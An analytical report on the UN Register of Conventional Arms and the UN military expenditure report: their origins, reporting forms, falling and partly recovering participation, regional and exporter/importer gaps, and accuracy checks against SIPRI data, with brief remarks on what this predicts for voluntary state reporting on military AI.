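# Voluntary reporting of arms transfers and military spending to the United Nations, and what its record predicts for reporting on military AI

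## What the two UN instruments ask states to report

The United Nations runs two voluntary military reporting systems. Since 1980 the General Assembly has asked all member states to report their military spending each year, and since 1991 it has also asked them to report their imports and exports of major weapons. The question is how far the record of these systems predicts the results of a possible third, in which states would voluntarily describe how they govern artificial intelligence in their armed forces.

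The older system is the UN Report on Military Expenditures (UNMILEX, or "the spending report"). The newer one is the UN Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA, or "the Register"), where "conventional" excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, asks states for both reports, then collects and publishes them. It classes both systems as confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that states take to reduce mistrust between them without limiting the weapons any of them may hold.

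### Where the two requests came from

The Assembly created the spending report in resolution 35/142 B of 1980, under the agenda heading of reducing military budgets. States need comparable figures before they can agree to cut their budgets, and a common form was a way to get them. No general agreement on cuts followed, and the stated purpose shifted towards transparency. "Reduction of military budgets" was still on the agenda in December 1991, as the UN General Assembly's *Provisional verbatim record of the 65th meeting* (1991) shows. But the Assembly's resolution that year calling on all states to take part was titled *Transparency of military expenditures* (1991). The new aim is easier to meet, because every return adds some transparency, whereas the 1980 aim required budgets to come down by agreement.

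The Register began with two draft resolutions that Colombia and Italy introduced in November 1988. The drafts became one resolution, under which the Secretary-General convened a group of governmental experts to study how states could make the arms trade more transparent. The experts ended their second session in late July 1990. Days later, Iraq invaded Kuwait with an army that foreign suppliers, especially the Soviet Union, had equipped over the previous decade. The experts met again in January 1991, just after the air war against Iraq began.

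The United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991) argued that governments which lack information about each other's arms purchases misperceive and miscalculate, and that this leads to some excessive build-ups. Its main practical recommendation was a universal register of arms transfers. It also distinguished openness, a government's general policy of making military information public, from transparency, the systematic supply of information on specific military matters under an arrangement with other states. A state can therefore be transparent about its tanks while disclosing almost nothing else about its military.

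The Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L on 9 December 1991 by 150 votes to none, with 2 abstentions and 14 members not voting (voting record, UN General Assembly, *Transparency in armaments*, 1991). In the preamble, the Assembly considers that more openness "could" build confidence, ease tensions and contribute to restraint in producing and transferring arms (UN General Assembly, *Transparency in Armaments*, 1991). The first operative paragraph uses the stronger "would". In the second, the Assembly declares its determination "to prevent the excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms".

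That language contains two claims. The first is that states that publish their arms deals will misread each other less. The second is that they will buy and sell fewer arms, or at least avoid purchases that alarm their neighbours. Evidence for the first claim would not establish the second. The resolution does not define "excessive" or "destabilizing", so readers of the returns have no threshold for judging a purchase. On its current page about the Register, UNODA also lists early warning as a benefit, reasoning that diplomats who see a build-up coming can act before it becomes a crisis.

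### A Register return, step by step

A government preparing a return first has to know which weapons count. The Assembly defined seven categories in 1991, mostly by weight, calibre or range:

| Category | Main test in the 1991 definition |
| --- | --- |
| I. Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a main gun of at least 75 mm |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Room for a squad of four or more infantry, or a weapon of at least 20 mm or an anti-tank missile launcher |
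| III. Large-calibre artillery | 100 mm or more, mainly for indirect fire |
| IV. Combat aircraft | Fixed or variable-geometry wings, armed to attack targets |
| V. Attack helicopters | Guided weapons with an integrated aiming system |
| VI. Warships | 850 tonnes or more, armed or equipped for military use |
| VII. Missiles and missile systems | Range of at least 25 km, including the launching equipment |

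The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, says these weapons were selected because they are used for attack and could therefore be the most destabilising. The list has changed slowly since 1991. In 2003 the artillery threshold was lowered to 75 mm, and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles were added to the missile category as an exception. The list now also includes armed drones, alongside combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It still excludes spare parts, components and technical know-how, although the experts of 1991 thought that transferring know-how could matter as much as transferring the weapon.

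The government then has to decide what counts as a transfer, and states have never agreed on a common definition. UNODA's handbook for the officials who compile returns, which appeared in Spanish as *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), treats a transfer as the passing of ownership and control from one state to another. If State A stations tanks in State B and sells them to State B when the mission ends, both should report a transfer, even though the sale doesn't move the tanks across a border. If State A ships tanks to its own troops in State B, neither state has anything to report. The Register covers only transfers between UN member states, so it excludes weapons that a government sends to a rebel group abroad.

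Each state also applies its own criteria to decide when a transfer took effect. A return covers one calendar year, the reporting year, so the exporter and the importer can report a delivery made around New Year under different years. A state that has no record of deliveries may report the transfers it authorised instead, with a note saying so.

An exporter's line might look like this (the states and figures are invented):

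| Category | Importing state | Number of items | State of origin, if not the exporter | Remarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. Battle tanks | State B | 24 | State C | Second-hand, 105 mm gun, refurbished before delivery |

The importer's return should contain the matching line, with the exporter in the second column. The core of the entry is the number of items, and remarks, such as the type of weapon, are optional. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022), whose lead author has advised the official reviews of the Register since 2013, compares two entries for 2021. Russia reported 12 combat aircraft for Vietnam without naming the type, while Belarus reported four MiG-29 fighters for Serbia. China, like Russia, gives only totals. A neighbour worried about an air force wants to know which aircraft it is getting, and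 the paper concludes that entries giving only totals do little for confidence-building.

States can report small arms and light weapons, but these are not one of the seven main categories. They range from revolvers and assault rifles to portable anti-aircraft launchers and mortars under 75 mm, the calibre at which the artillery category now starts. From 2003, states could report them as supplementary information. Since 2016 they have had a separate form under the "seven plus one" formula, by which a government "in a position to do so" reports them alongside the seven. Whether they should become an eighth category has long been disputed.

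The rest of a return is optional. States may add background information on the weapons their forces already hold, the weapons they buy from their own industry, and their policies on arms transfers. In 1991 the Assembly invited such data as a temporary measure, "pending the expansion of the Register", and asked a panel of experts to work out how holdings and domestic purchases could soon be added to the main request, but they never have been. A country that builds its own tanks can therefore re-equip its army and truthfully report nothing in the main part of the form, while a neighbour that buys the same number abroad has to declare every one.

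A state with no transfers to declare can submit a nil report, and it counts as a participant like any other. A nil report is useful for confidence-building because the government is stating that it acquired no major weapons from abroad that year. A government with no plans to import or export major weapons over the next three years can tick a box to file a rolling nil report, which is valid for that period.

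Returns for each calendar year are due by 31 May of the following year. The original deadline was 30 April, and the first returns, for 1992, were due in April 1993. Under the 1991 resolution, the Register was open to representatives of member states, who could also see background information on request. Returns are now published in an online database that anyone can read. The database updates automatically when a state files online, according to UNODA's February 2026 request for the next round of returns (UNODA, 2026). The Secretary-General's compilation of government returns for 2025 ran to 157 pages (United Nations, 2025).

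### A spending return, step by step

The spending report has a simpler subject and a looser format. The Assembly asks states to report by 30 April their military spending for the latest fiscal year for which they have data. In its request for the 2026 round, UNODA (2026) offers four forms and lets each government choose.

The standardized form is the most demanding. On it a state breaks its spending down by type of cost, such as personnel or procurement, and by branch of the armed forces, in considerable detail. The simplified form has the same logic and fewer cells. One invented line from a simplified return, in millions of the national currency, could read:

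| Type of cost | Land forces | Naval forces | Air forces | Other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personnel | 410 | 120 | 190 | 80 | 800 |

The single-figure form has only one entry, for example "total military expenditure: 1,460". The nil form is for states with no military spending. A government may also send a report it has already prepared for another international or regional organisation.

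The Assembly invites states to explain their figures in remarks, for example by giving spending as a share of national income, noting major changes since the last return, or describing their defence policy and doctrine. UNODA also encourages states with military space programmes to mention what they spend on them. All of this is optional, so a state that reports a single total counts as a participant just as much as one that breaks down its budget by service and purpose. A neighbour can learn from the total roughly how much money the armed forces have, but not whether it went on pensions or missiles.

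### What the Assembly left out

Neither instrument legally obliges states to report. The 1991 resolution "calls upon" states to report imports and exports and "invites" them to supply background information. In UN drafting "calls upon" is the stronger phrase, but both are requests. UNODA opens its 2023 handbook by saying that governments have committed themselves to annual reports, which goes further than the resolution. Daniël Prins, then head of the UNODA branch responsible for the Register, told IPS that most countries had reported at some time, but "on a year on year basis we don't receive the complete picture" (*U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting*, 2014). In 2025, 75 of the 193 member states filed a Register return and 66 filed a spending return.

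Nobody verifies the answers either. UNODA's handbook lists the Secretariat's tasks as sending requests and reminders, providing training and technical help, and maintaining the database, but not checking returns against the facts. The Register does allow one kind of test, because every transfer has two parties and both should report it. UNODA's *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) calls this a "built-in verification mechanism" but admits that not all reported transfers match. The term overstates what the comparison can do. It works only if both states report, and even then it can expose a discrepancy without showing which side is wrong. The resolution does not assign anyone to find out. The spending report does not allow even this comparison, because a defence budget has no second party who could report the same money.

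A state faces no penalty under either instrument for failing to report, or for filing a report that its neighbours do not believe. At most, the Secretariat may send it a reminder.

A less obvious omission is a body in which states must meet and answer questions about their returns. UNODA suggests in the handbook that returns could serve as the basis for regular talks between neighbours on defence plans and needs, but leaves the neighbours to arrange them. Holtom and colleagues note that such consultations are usually confidential, so outsiders seldom learn whether they took place. This omission bears directly on the aims of 1991. Publication alone may reassure a rival, but if reassurance depends on a government explaining why it bought 24 tanks, the instruments provide no meeting where it must do so.

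### How the Register changes

The Assembly set up regular reviews of the Register. About every three years, the Secretary-General appoints a group of governmental experts to examine how the Register is working and recommend changes, which the Assembly then takes up in a resolution. The experts do not check whether states' returns are true. A technical panel settled the first procedures in 1992, and ten expert groups followed between 1994 and 2022. The spending report has no fixed review cycle, though expert groups reviewed it in 2010–2011 and 2016–2017.

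The Register's expert groups have made mostly modest changes. The 1997 group proposed the move to the May deadline and encouraged states to use the remarks column. The 2000 group recommended regional workshops and a simpler nil form. By 2016 the experts were seriously concerned about a decline in reporting since 2008. They proposed the three-year nil form because fewer nil reports were coming in, and drew up a questionnaire asking governments what was stopping them from reporting. Their report, United Nations (2016), lists officials from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the group's members.

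Expert groups decide by consensus, so any one of those governments could block a recommendation. This rule has slowed change on small arms. The experts have discussed them since 2000, and the result after a quarter of a century is the "plus one".

The most recent expert group met for three separate weeks between December 2024 and May 2025, according to UNODA. The transcript of the opening session, Ebo (2024), in *Group of Governmental Experts*, shows that the meetings were closed. Researchers and civil society representatives could give presentations in informal sessions but then had to leave the room. The first week's programme included talks on uncrewed maritime systems and ammunition as possible additions. The elected chair, María Jimena Schiaffino of Argentina, told the experts that participation was at its lowest level since the Register began, and named the military use of artificial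 intelligence as one of the challenges the Register faced. The Register has no obvious place for military AI because all seven of its categories cover objects that an official can count as they change hands, which excludes software such as a targeting program.

The UN General Assembly lists the group's report as document A/80/121 for its autumn 2025 session. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly decided, in resolution 80/28, to adapt the Register's scope along the lines the report recommended. The resolution kept reporting voluntary and left holdings and domestic purchases in the optional part. The next expert group is due in 2027–2028.

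## How many states report, and which ones

About two-thirds of UN member states filed a Register return for 2001, the best year on record. Only a fifth did for 2020. The number has nearly doubled since, to 75 states in 2025, or 39 per cent of the membership. Fewer states filed the spending report, but the pattern was similar, with a fall from 81 states for 2001 to as few as 30 in the late 2010s and a recovery to 66 in 2025.

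| Year the data describe | Year of submission | Register, early count | Register, later count | Spending report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the 1990s | following year | over 90 | – | – |
| 2001 | 2002 | 124 | – | 81 |
| 2016 and 2017 | 2017 and 2018 | under 50 | – | – |
| 2019 | 2020 | 40 | – | 44 |
| 2020 | 2021 | 39 | 41 | 43 |
| 2021 | 2022 | 56 | 65 | 36 |
| 2022 | 2023 | 70 | 79 | 62 |
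| 2023 | 2024 | 69 | 72 | 57 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 75 | 76 | 66 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 72 | – | – |

Most of the early counts for 2019 to 2022 come from *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, an annual chapter by Wezeman and Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). These counts cover the returns received by 31 December each year. The later counts from 2021 onwards, and the figure for 2026, come from slides that the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) Secretariat presented on 27 August 2026. The 2013 treaty requires its parties to report their arms transfers every year, in nearly the same categories as the Register. UNODA gave its own totals for 2025 in the requests it sent to governments in February 2026, so its totals for 2026 should appear in early 2027.

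In the Register's first eight years, 149 governments took part at least once, 146 of them UN members, according to United Nations (2000). The number of returns peaked in 2002 and never reached that level again. In 2003, a group of experts reviewing the Register concluded that it had "entered a period of increased participation" (United Nations (2003)).

According to UNODA, 175 states have filed at least one Register return, which leaves 18 member states that never have. About 100 of those 175 did not file in 2025. Reporting on military spending is also irregular, which the totals can hide. Wezeman and Wezeman found that the number of states reporting their spending barely changed between the 2020 and 2021 rounds, even though ten states joined and nine others dropped out.

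### Why sources disagree about the same year

Sources give at least five figures for the number of states that reported to the Register for 2022 (64, 70, 74, 77 and 79), and all five are defensible.

The 70 returns are those that Wezeman and Wezeman could find on 31 December 2023, seven months after the deadline. More arrived later. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, gives 74 for October 2024 and 77 for October 2025. By August 2026 the total was 79, according to the ATT Secretariat. Of these, 64 were in the Register's online database and 15, nearly a fifth, were only on UNODA's website.

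Some sources also count returns by the year they arrived, and others by the year they describe. UNODA reports in its yearbook for 2024 that 74 states submitted in 2023 and 65 in 2024. Each total covers one round of reporting, and most of the returns in it describe the year before. The difference matters when a government files for more than one year at once. The United States filed its returns for both 2021 and 2022 in 2023, so it counts once in a table arranged by submission year, under 2023, and twice in a table arranged by data year, under 2021 and 2022.

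Official totals change too. UNODA's yearbook lists 65 Register returns for the 2024 round, but in February 2026 UNODA put the number at 71. The total for spending returns rose from 57 in the yearbook to 58 (UNODA). The most likely reason is that some returns arrived late.

Forwarding reports from the Arms Trade Treaty causes a further delay. Since 2022, a party to the treaty has been able to tick a box on its treaty report that lets UNODA use the report as a Register return. The treaty's secretariat forwards these reports in batches. Malta ticked the box on its report for 2024, but in early October 2025 Stohl and Bramlett still listed it as having reported to the treaty and not to the Register.

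This makes it risky to compare a fresh count with an old one. The table shows 76 returns for 2024 and 72 for 2025, but the 76 includes more than a year of late returns and the 72 less than three months of them. At a similar stage, on 5 October 2025, the count for 2024 was 68, so the 2026 round was slightly ahead of the one before it.

### A long fall and a partial recovery

At least 65 states filed reports during 2024, compared with 39 in the 2021 round. The chair of the latest expert group called participation the lowest ever in December 2024, but that claim was three years out of date.

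The worry behind the remark was still reasonable. The number of states reporting to the Register fell by 85 between the returns for 2001 and those for 2020, and by 2025 it had risen by 36, a little over two-fifths of the loss. Participation remains well below its level in the 1990s, when more than 90 states reported in most years even though the UN had fewer members. The pandemic explains little of the fall. The returns for 2019 and 2020 were due in its first two years, but the count had not exceeded 48 in any year since 2014.

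The spending report has regained more of the participants it lost than the Register has, about 36 of the 51 that it lost between its peak and its low. This comparison helps to separate the two main explanations for the Register's recovery: the forwarding of treaty reports and a UNODA campaign to get more governments to report.

For 2020, the last year before the box existed, 52 treaty parties published a report under the treaty, but only 34 of them also filed with the Register, according to Wezeman and Wezeman. The other 18, including Italy, had done most of the work for a Register report but did not submit one, so they were obvious candidates for forwarding. In the first round with the box, the number of Register reports rose by 17. Wezeman and Wezeman think the box was a significant reason, and the record on military spending supports their view. Governments have no treaty report on spending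 to forward, and the number of spending returns fell from 43 to 36 in the same round. If governments had simply become keener on transparency in 2022, both counts should have gone up.

In 2023, returns to the Register rose from 56 to 70 and spending reports rose from 36 to 62. Forwarding cannot account for the rise in spending reports. Both increases followed what Wezeman and Wezeman describe as special efforts by UNODA to encourage participation. Around this time, UNODA ran online training workshops with the UN's disarmament research institute, updated its guidance and approached governments directly. SIPRI had also published a guide in September 2022 that showed officials how to fill in the spending form from budget documents their governments had already made public. Of the 168 states whose spending SIPRI tried to estimate for 2022, 148 published a budget, so most governments only needed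 to copy figures from one document into another.

The argument that outreach increased reporting is based on timing, since there was no comparison group of states without workshops. The next two rounds are consistent with it, as both counts fell slightly in 2024 and rose in 2025, while the number of treaty reports available for forwarding stayed the same. Something common to the two instruments was affecting both counts, and UNODA's attention is one possibility.

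The ATT Secretariat's figures allow a rough estimate of how much forwarding contributed:

| Year the data describe | Register returns | Treaty reports authorised for forwarding | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 65 | 31 | 34 |
| 2022 | 79 | 35 | 44 |
| 2023 | 72 | 41 | 31 |
| 2024 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2025 | 72 | 41 | 31 |

The last column is roughly the number of states that still send their own return to the Register. In four of the five years it is below 41, the total for 2020. If this reading is right, the whole recovery came from forwarding, which hid a further decline in direct reporting.

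That reading goes too far, because many of the states that tick the box would have reported anyway. Germany, for example, was reporting long before the box existed. If the 41 forwarding states would otherwise have filed with the Register at the rate treaty parties did for 2020 (34 out of 52, or 65 per cent), about 27 of them would have reported for 2024 without the box, and forwarding added about 14 returns. That would be two-fifths of the 35 returns the Register gained between 2020 and 2024, with outreach and everything else accounting for the rest. If all 18 of the states that had reported only to the treaty came in through the box, its share would be about half. These are estimates from a single year's behaviour, and the true share could be higher. The latest expert group, whose report Stohl and Bramlett quote, said only that "a sizeable proportion" of the returns for 2021 to 2023 had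 come through the treaty's secretariat.

Forwarding treaty reports could add few more states to the Register. The number of authorised reports has stayed at 41 for three years, about half of the treaty reports that states submit. In October 2025 Stohl and Bramlett found 15 treaty parties that had reported to the treaty for 2024 but not to the Register. One of them, Palestine, is a UN observer and does not file Register returns. The Register would gain the other 14 if they all ticked the box to authorise forwarding.

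The recovery has also not extended to reporting on the weapons a state already holds or buys from its own industry, because a treaty report covers only exports and imports. Holdings were included by 19 of the 39 reporting states for 2020, 18 of 56 for 2021 and 12 of 70 for 2022. The number of states reporting domestic purchases fell from eight to four and stayed there. New reporters that left out their holdings would lower the share of states disclosing them but not the number, so some states that used to disclose their holdings must have stopped. One possible reason is that a government that ticks a box to share its treaty report, instead of filling in the Register's own form, no longer fills in the pages on holdings.

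### Where the reporting states are

Europe supplies half or more of the returns to both instruments.

| Region | Register, 2021 data | Register, 2022 data | Register, 2024 data | Spending report, 2021 data | Spending report, 2022 data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 34 | 37 | 34 | 26 | 36 |
| Americas | 5 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Asia and Oceania | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Africa | 5 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
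| Middle East | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 70 | 68 | 36 | 62 |

The 2021 and 2022 columns show the Wezemans' December counts. The 2024 column shows, by region, the states that Stohl and Bramlett list as having reported by 5 October 2025. Türkiye is included in the Middle East.

The biggest change is in the Americas, where the number of Register returns tripled in one round. The box was available from 2022, but the jump came in 2023, after UNODA's campaign. But of the 15 states in the Americas that reported for 2024, 11 had used the box to authorise forwarding on a public treaty report, as had five of the eight in Africa and 15 of the 34 in Europe. Most likely, outreach prompted these governments to report and the box made it easy for them to agree. The expert group also found that forwarding had made a difference in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, where few states had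 reported in the 2010s.

Africa still has the lowest rate of reporting on military spending. Only one of its more than 50 states filed a return for 2022, and none did for 2021. The rate in the Middle East is nearly as low, although SIPRI (2026) estimates that the region spent $218 billion on its militaries in 2025, compared with $58 billion for all of Africa. The official returns therefore offer states in either region very little reassurance about their neighbours.

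Reporting now divides as sharply by membership of the Arms Trade Treaty as by geography. Of the 68 states that had filed a Register return for 2024 by October 2025, 62 were parties to the treaty. The other six were Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine. More than half of the treaty's parties reported to the Register, compared with fewer than one in ten of the nearly 80 UN members outside the treaty. The General Assembly set up the Register for every member state, but in practice it now depends mostly on governments that have accepted a legal duty under the treaty to compile the same information.

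### Large exporters report, large importers often do not

The largest arms exporters have reported almost routinely. Each year the Wezemans compare the returns with SIPRI's list of the ten largest exporters of major arms over the latest five years. Two of the ten, the United States and China, did not report for 2020, although both had reported every year for a decade. Only the United States was missing for 2021, because of staffing problems, and only Russia was missing for 2022, which was just the second year it had skipped since the Register began. Russia and Ukraine both filed returns for 2021 in mid-2022, after Russia's invasion.

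States that miss the deadline often report later. The United States, for example, reported late for 2019, 2020 and 2021. But the list of states that had reported for 2024 by October 2025 does not include the United States, Russia or France, and it is unusual for three exporters of that size to be missing at once. Going by UNODA's total of 75, seven more states reported before the end of the year, and any of the three may have been among them.

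Large importers have a much worse record. Seven of the ten largest were missing for 2020: Saudi Arabia, Egypt, China, Algeria, Qatar, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Four of the ten were missing for both 2021 and 2022, and they were the same four each time. Their histories differ:

| Importer | Record with the Register up to the 2023 round |
| --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | Has never reported |
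| Egypt | Reported once, for 1992 |
| Qatar | Reported three times |
| Pakistan | Reported 22 times, most recently for 2015 |

Saudi Arabia and Egypt never made a practice of reporting, while Pakistan reported for more than two decades and then stopped. A reminder or a simpler form is unlikely to have the same effect on both kinds of state. None of the four was on the list for 2024 either.

The Register was a response to Iraq's imported arsenal, yet two of the three large buyers that have seldom or never reported are also in the Gulf.

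### The largest military budgets are missing

Participation in the spending report is weakest among the largest spenders. In the 2023 round, which had the highest participation in years, four of the five largest did not take part. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, the United States last filed a return for 2015, Russia for 2020 and China for 2021, while Saudi Arabia has never filed one.

The 43 states that reported for 2020 accounted for 25 per cent of the world's military spending, and the 36 that reported for 2021 accounted for 20 per cent. According to SIPRI, in 2025 the United States spent $954 billion, China about $336 billion, Russia about $190 billion and Saudi Arabia about $83 billion, which together made up 54 per cent of the world total. If those four did not report and all 189 other member states reported in full, the spending report would still cover less than half of world military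 spending.

Some absences have been shorter. The United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil reported for 2019 and then missed the following round. Eight of the 15 largest spenders didn't report for 2021. They included the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Spain, which all publish detailed budgets at home, so a wish to keep the totals secret can't explain their absence.

### How the Register can cover most of the arms trade

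UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume. Two features of the trade make this estimate plausible, even though little more than a third of states report.

Arms exports are concentrated in a few countries, so a handful of returns can account for most of the weapons sold. A transfer appears in the Register if either the exporter or the importer reports it. Saudi Arabia has never filed a return, but exporters' returns list tanks and aircraft sold to it.

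Suppose, for example, that states trade 100 tanks in a year. The largest exporter sells 40, the next three sell 45 between them, and dozens of small exporters sell the other 15. If the four large exporters report and the small ones do not, exporters' reports cover 85 tanks. If importers report a third of the remaining 15, the Register covers 90 per cent of the trade, even though most of the world's governments have not reported.

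On the same figures, this result is fragile. If the largest exporter misses the deadline, reports from the other three still cover 45 tanks, and importers may report a third of the remaining 55, or about 18. One missing report would therefore cut coverage from 90 per cent to about 63. Coverage would stay at 90 per cent if 30 small states that import no major weapons stopped reporting.

The 90 per cent figure is therefore best read as describing a good year, after the late returns have come in. UNODA bases the estimate on "relatively consistent reporting by the world's largest arms exporters". That was a fair description of the 2010s, but it fits the 2020s less well because the United States, China and Russia have each missed at least one deadline. The United States, which the Wezemans call by far the largest exporter in the world, did not submit its return for 2021 until 2023, so the Register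 had no American account of that year's exports until then. The estimate also depends on reporting states having reported everything, and comparisons with other data show that they often have not. It can cover only the kinds of weapon and transfer included in the Register.

Even with high coverage, readers also learn less than they would if every state reported. When only the exporter files, the buyer has told its neighbours nothing, and readers cannot cross-check the entry. A sale that neither side reports is missing from the Register altogether. Any shipment of Russian aircraft to Egypt in 2022, for example, would be missing because neither government sent a return for that year.

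When a state doesn't report its military spending, no other state's return can fill the gap, as it can for an arms transfer. The same would be true of returns in which states described their own rules for military AI. The spending report covered between a fifth and a quarter of world spending in the two years the Wezemans measured, and that is a closer guide to the likely coverage of such returns than the Register's 90 per cent.

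## How accurate and complete the reports are

Many returns leave out weapons or spending that researchers can find in public sources. Where both the exporter and the importer reported to the Register for 2017, their returns agreed on at most a quarter of the transfers. The United States left at least 17 combat aircraft out of its return for 2022. China's official figure for military spending in 2017 was more than a quarter below SIPRI's estimate.

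The UN publishes the spending figures to encourage others to verify and analyse them, according to UNODA's *Military Expenditures*. A small group of researchers at SIPRI has done much of that work for both instruments, so the evidence depends heavily on one institute's methods and judgement.

### Two ways to check a return

One way to check the reports is to compare mirror data, the exporter's and importer's entries for the same transfer. A mismatch does not show which side is wrong, and the comparison cannot detect a sale that both governments leave out.

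The other check is to compare returns with a database built from open sources. SIPRI's researchers collect national export reports, officials' statements, company and customs information and press reports, and look for deliveries that should have appeared in a return. This can catch a sale that neither side reported. *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Siemon Wezeman, 2019) gives the example of at least four T-72B3 tanks that Russia delivered to Belarus. Public announcements in 2017 described the delivery and later the tanks' use in an exercise, but neither government reported the transfer.

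Many of the figures in SIPRI's database are estimates, and it will miss a delivery that leaves no public trace. It also relies partly on the Register, which Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, call an important source for the database, especially for the number of weapons and the year of delivery. If a government misreports a sale and no other source covers the sale, the database may repeat the error.

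Comparing two reports by the same government is a much weaker test. Wezeman found that states that reported their 2017 transfers both to the Register and under the Arms Trade Treaty gave almost identical data in each report. If the same officials compile both, one would expect the data to match whether or not they are right.

Both of the stronger checks need evidence from outside the return, such as another government's entry or a press report of a delivery. There would be much less outside evidence of a state's internal rules for testing military AI, so a return describing those rules would be harder to check.

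### Matching the returns for 2017

Wezeman applied both checks to the returns for 2017, which 48 states had filed by March 2019. He counted lines, each of which is a single entry for a transfer. Poland's return, for example, had four lines for battle tanks: 23 to Czechia, three to Germany, one to the United States, and seven of a different kind, also to the United States.

That year 29 states reported exports, in 306 lines, and 30 states reported imports, in 83 lines. Italy had given only totals for each weapon category, without naming the buyers, so Wezeman set aside its six lines and worked with the remaining 300. He counted two lines as a match in any of three cases:

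- Both states reported the same number of the same weapon.
- The two numbers differed by no more than about 25 per cent.
- One or both states gave no description, but the numbers in the category were roughly the same.

By these rules, 40 armoured vehicles on one side and 36 on the other would be a match, while 40 and 20 would not.

| Result | Exporters' lines | Importers' lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
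| Match | 20 | 20 |
| No match, although both states filed a return | 61 | 33 |
| No counterpart, because the other state filed nothing | 141 | 7 |
| Outside the Register's categories, not for military use, or a mistake in the number | 78 | 23 |
| Total | 300 | 83 |

Only the first two rows allow a comparison. They contain 81 lines from exporters, of which 20 (25 per cent) matched. Among importers, 20 of the 53 comparable lines (38 per cent) matched.

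Assuming one line per transfer, the two sides agreed on between 18 and 25 per cent of transfers. Neither rate gives this share exactly. It is a range because an unmatched line from an exporter and one from an importer may describe the same sale with very different numbers, or two separate sales, each reported by only one side. There were 81 transfers in all if the importers' 33 unmatched lines all belonged to sales that exporters had also reported, and 114 if none did.

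The matching rules were loose, so strict agreement was probably even rarer. If two governments each reported ten aircraft without naming the type, their reports counted as agreeing, although they may have meant different aircraft. The published totals also suggest that some pairs were counted as matches even though their figures differed by more than the 25 per cent rule allowed. For armoured combat vehicles, the matched lines add up to 70 vehicles in the exporters' returns and 113 in the importers', a gap of well over 25 per cent.

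Matches also varied widely by type of weapon. Missiles and launchers made up 5,920 of the 6,061 items in the exporters' matched lines. Exporters reported 154 attack helicopters and 19 warships, and no importer's return confirmed any of them.

The largest group of exporters' lines had no counterpart in importers' reports. This was because few importers took part, so these lines can't be used to judge accuracy. A repeat of the study might now produce different results, because more states in the Americas take part and many returns reach the Register as treaty reports. Three-quarters of the states that reported for 2017 were in Europe.

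### Why honest returns can disagree

A mismatch between two governments' reports is weak evidence of deception, because governments use different dates and definitions of a transfer, which the Register allows. The United States, for example, does not report weapons it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the states that receive them often do. Two governments may also put the same vehicle in different categories, or one may decide that it doesn't belong in any.

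Exporters' and importers' reports can also differ when a country buys kits or components and assembles the weapons itself. Exporters generally do not report the kits. The buyer sometimes reports the finished weapons as purchases from its own industry, in the optional part of the form, where there is no exporter's entry to compare them with.

Some errors are clerical. Japan listed its 2017 imports as exports, and Wezeman counted them as imports. Austria, Moldova, Monaco and Mongolia submitted their reports to a database the UN had discontinued, which is probably why the UN's annual compilation omitted those reports.

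States also report items the Register does not ask for, which made up about a quarter of the lines on each side. For many years, most of the lines in British export returns have been museum pieces or collectors' items. The United Kingdom usually notes this in the remarks column, so readers can exclude them, but anyone who adds up every line will overstate British arms exports. Several Central European states have been less clear about weapons they sent abroad for destruction or repair, or that were only passing through. Slovakia listed armoured vehicles as exports to Egypt and Czechia when they had probably only been in Slovakia for an overhaul.

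These explanations cannot account for every mismatch, and the returns rarely show which one applies. A state that wants to know how many tanks its neighbour received has either two different official figures or one figure and a blank entry.

### Weapons missing from the returns

The United States reported delivering 44 combat aircraft to seven countries in 2022. Wezeman and Wezeman found at least 17 more in other public sources: 12 for Qatar, four for South Korea and one for India. The total was therefore at least 61 aircraft, and the US report covered at most 72 per cent of them.

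Qatar filed no return for 2022, so mirror data could not have exposed the largest part of this gap. The open-source check found it because reports of the deliveries were public. The Wezemans do not name the types of aircraft, and part of the difference may reflect disagreement over what counts as a combat aircraft. Even so, the case weakens UNODA's estimate of 90 per cent coverage, which assumes complete returns from the large exporters.

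Researchers at SIPRI have found similar gaps in other years. The cases below come from Wezeman, Wezeman and colleagues and Wezeman and Wezeman.

| Exporter | Year of delivery | Weapons missing from its return | Buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2017 | 18 attack helicopters | South Korea |
| United States | 2017 | 3 attack helicopters | Indonesia |
| Russia | 2017 | Up to 15 combat aircraft and 15 attack helicopters | Egypt |
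| Russia | 2018 | 2 submarines | Algeria |
| Russia | 2020 | An estimated 19 combat aircraft | Egypt, Syria and Algeria |
| China | 2015–2016 | 3 frigates | Algeria |
| China | 2017–2018 | 6 combat aircraft | Sudan |

None of these buyers had filed a return that could have exposed the gap. The researchers chose the cases as examples, so the table does not show how often exporters leave weapons out. But the omissions include some of the most powerful weapons the Register covers, among them combat aircraft, which are as likely to interest a neighbouring state as anything else on the form.

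Secrecy probably does not explain some of these omissions, since the Russian president's office had mentioned the deliveries to Egypt and American officials had spoken publicly about the helicopters. Bromley and Wezeman's *Transparency in arms transfers* describes many cases in which a state left a transfer out of its Register return but had published it elsewhere, for example in its national export report. Some of these discrepancies arose because the two reports used different definitions, but in other cases the state failed to report a transfer that the Register clearly covered.

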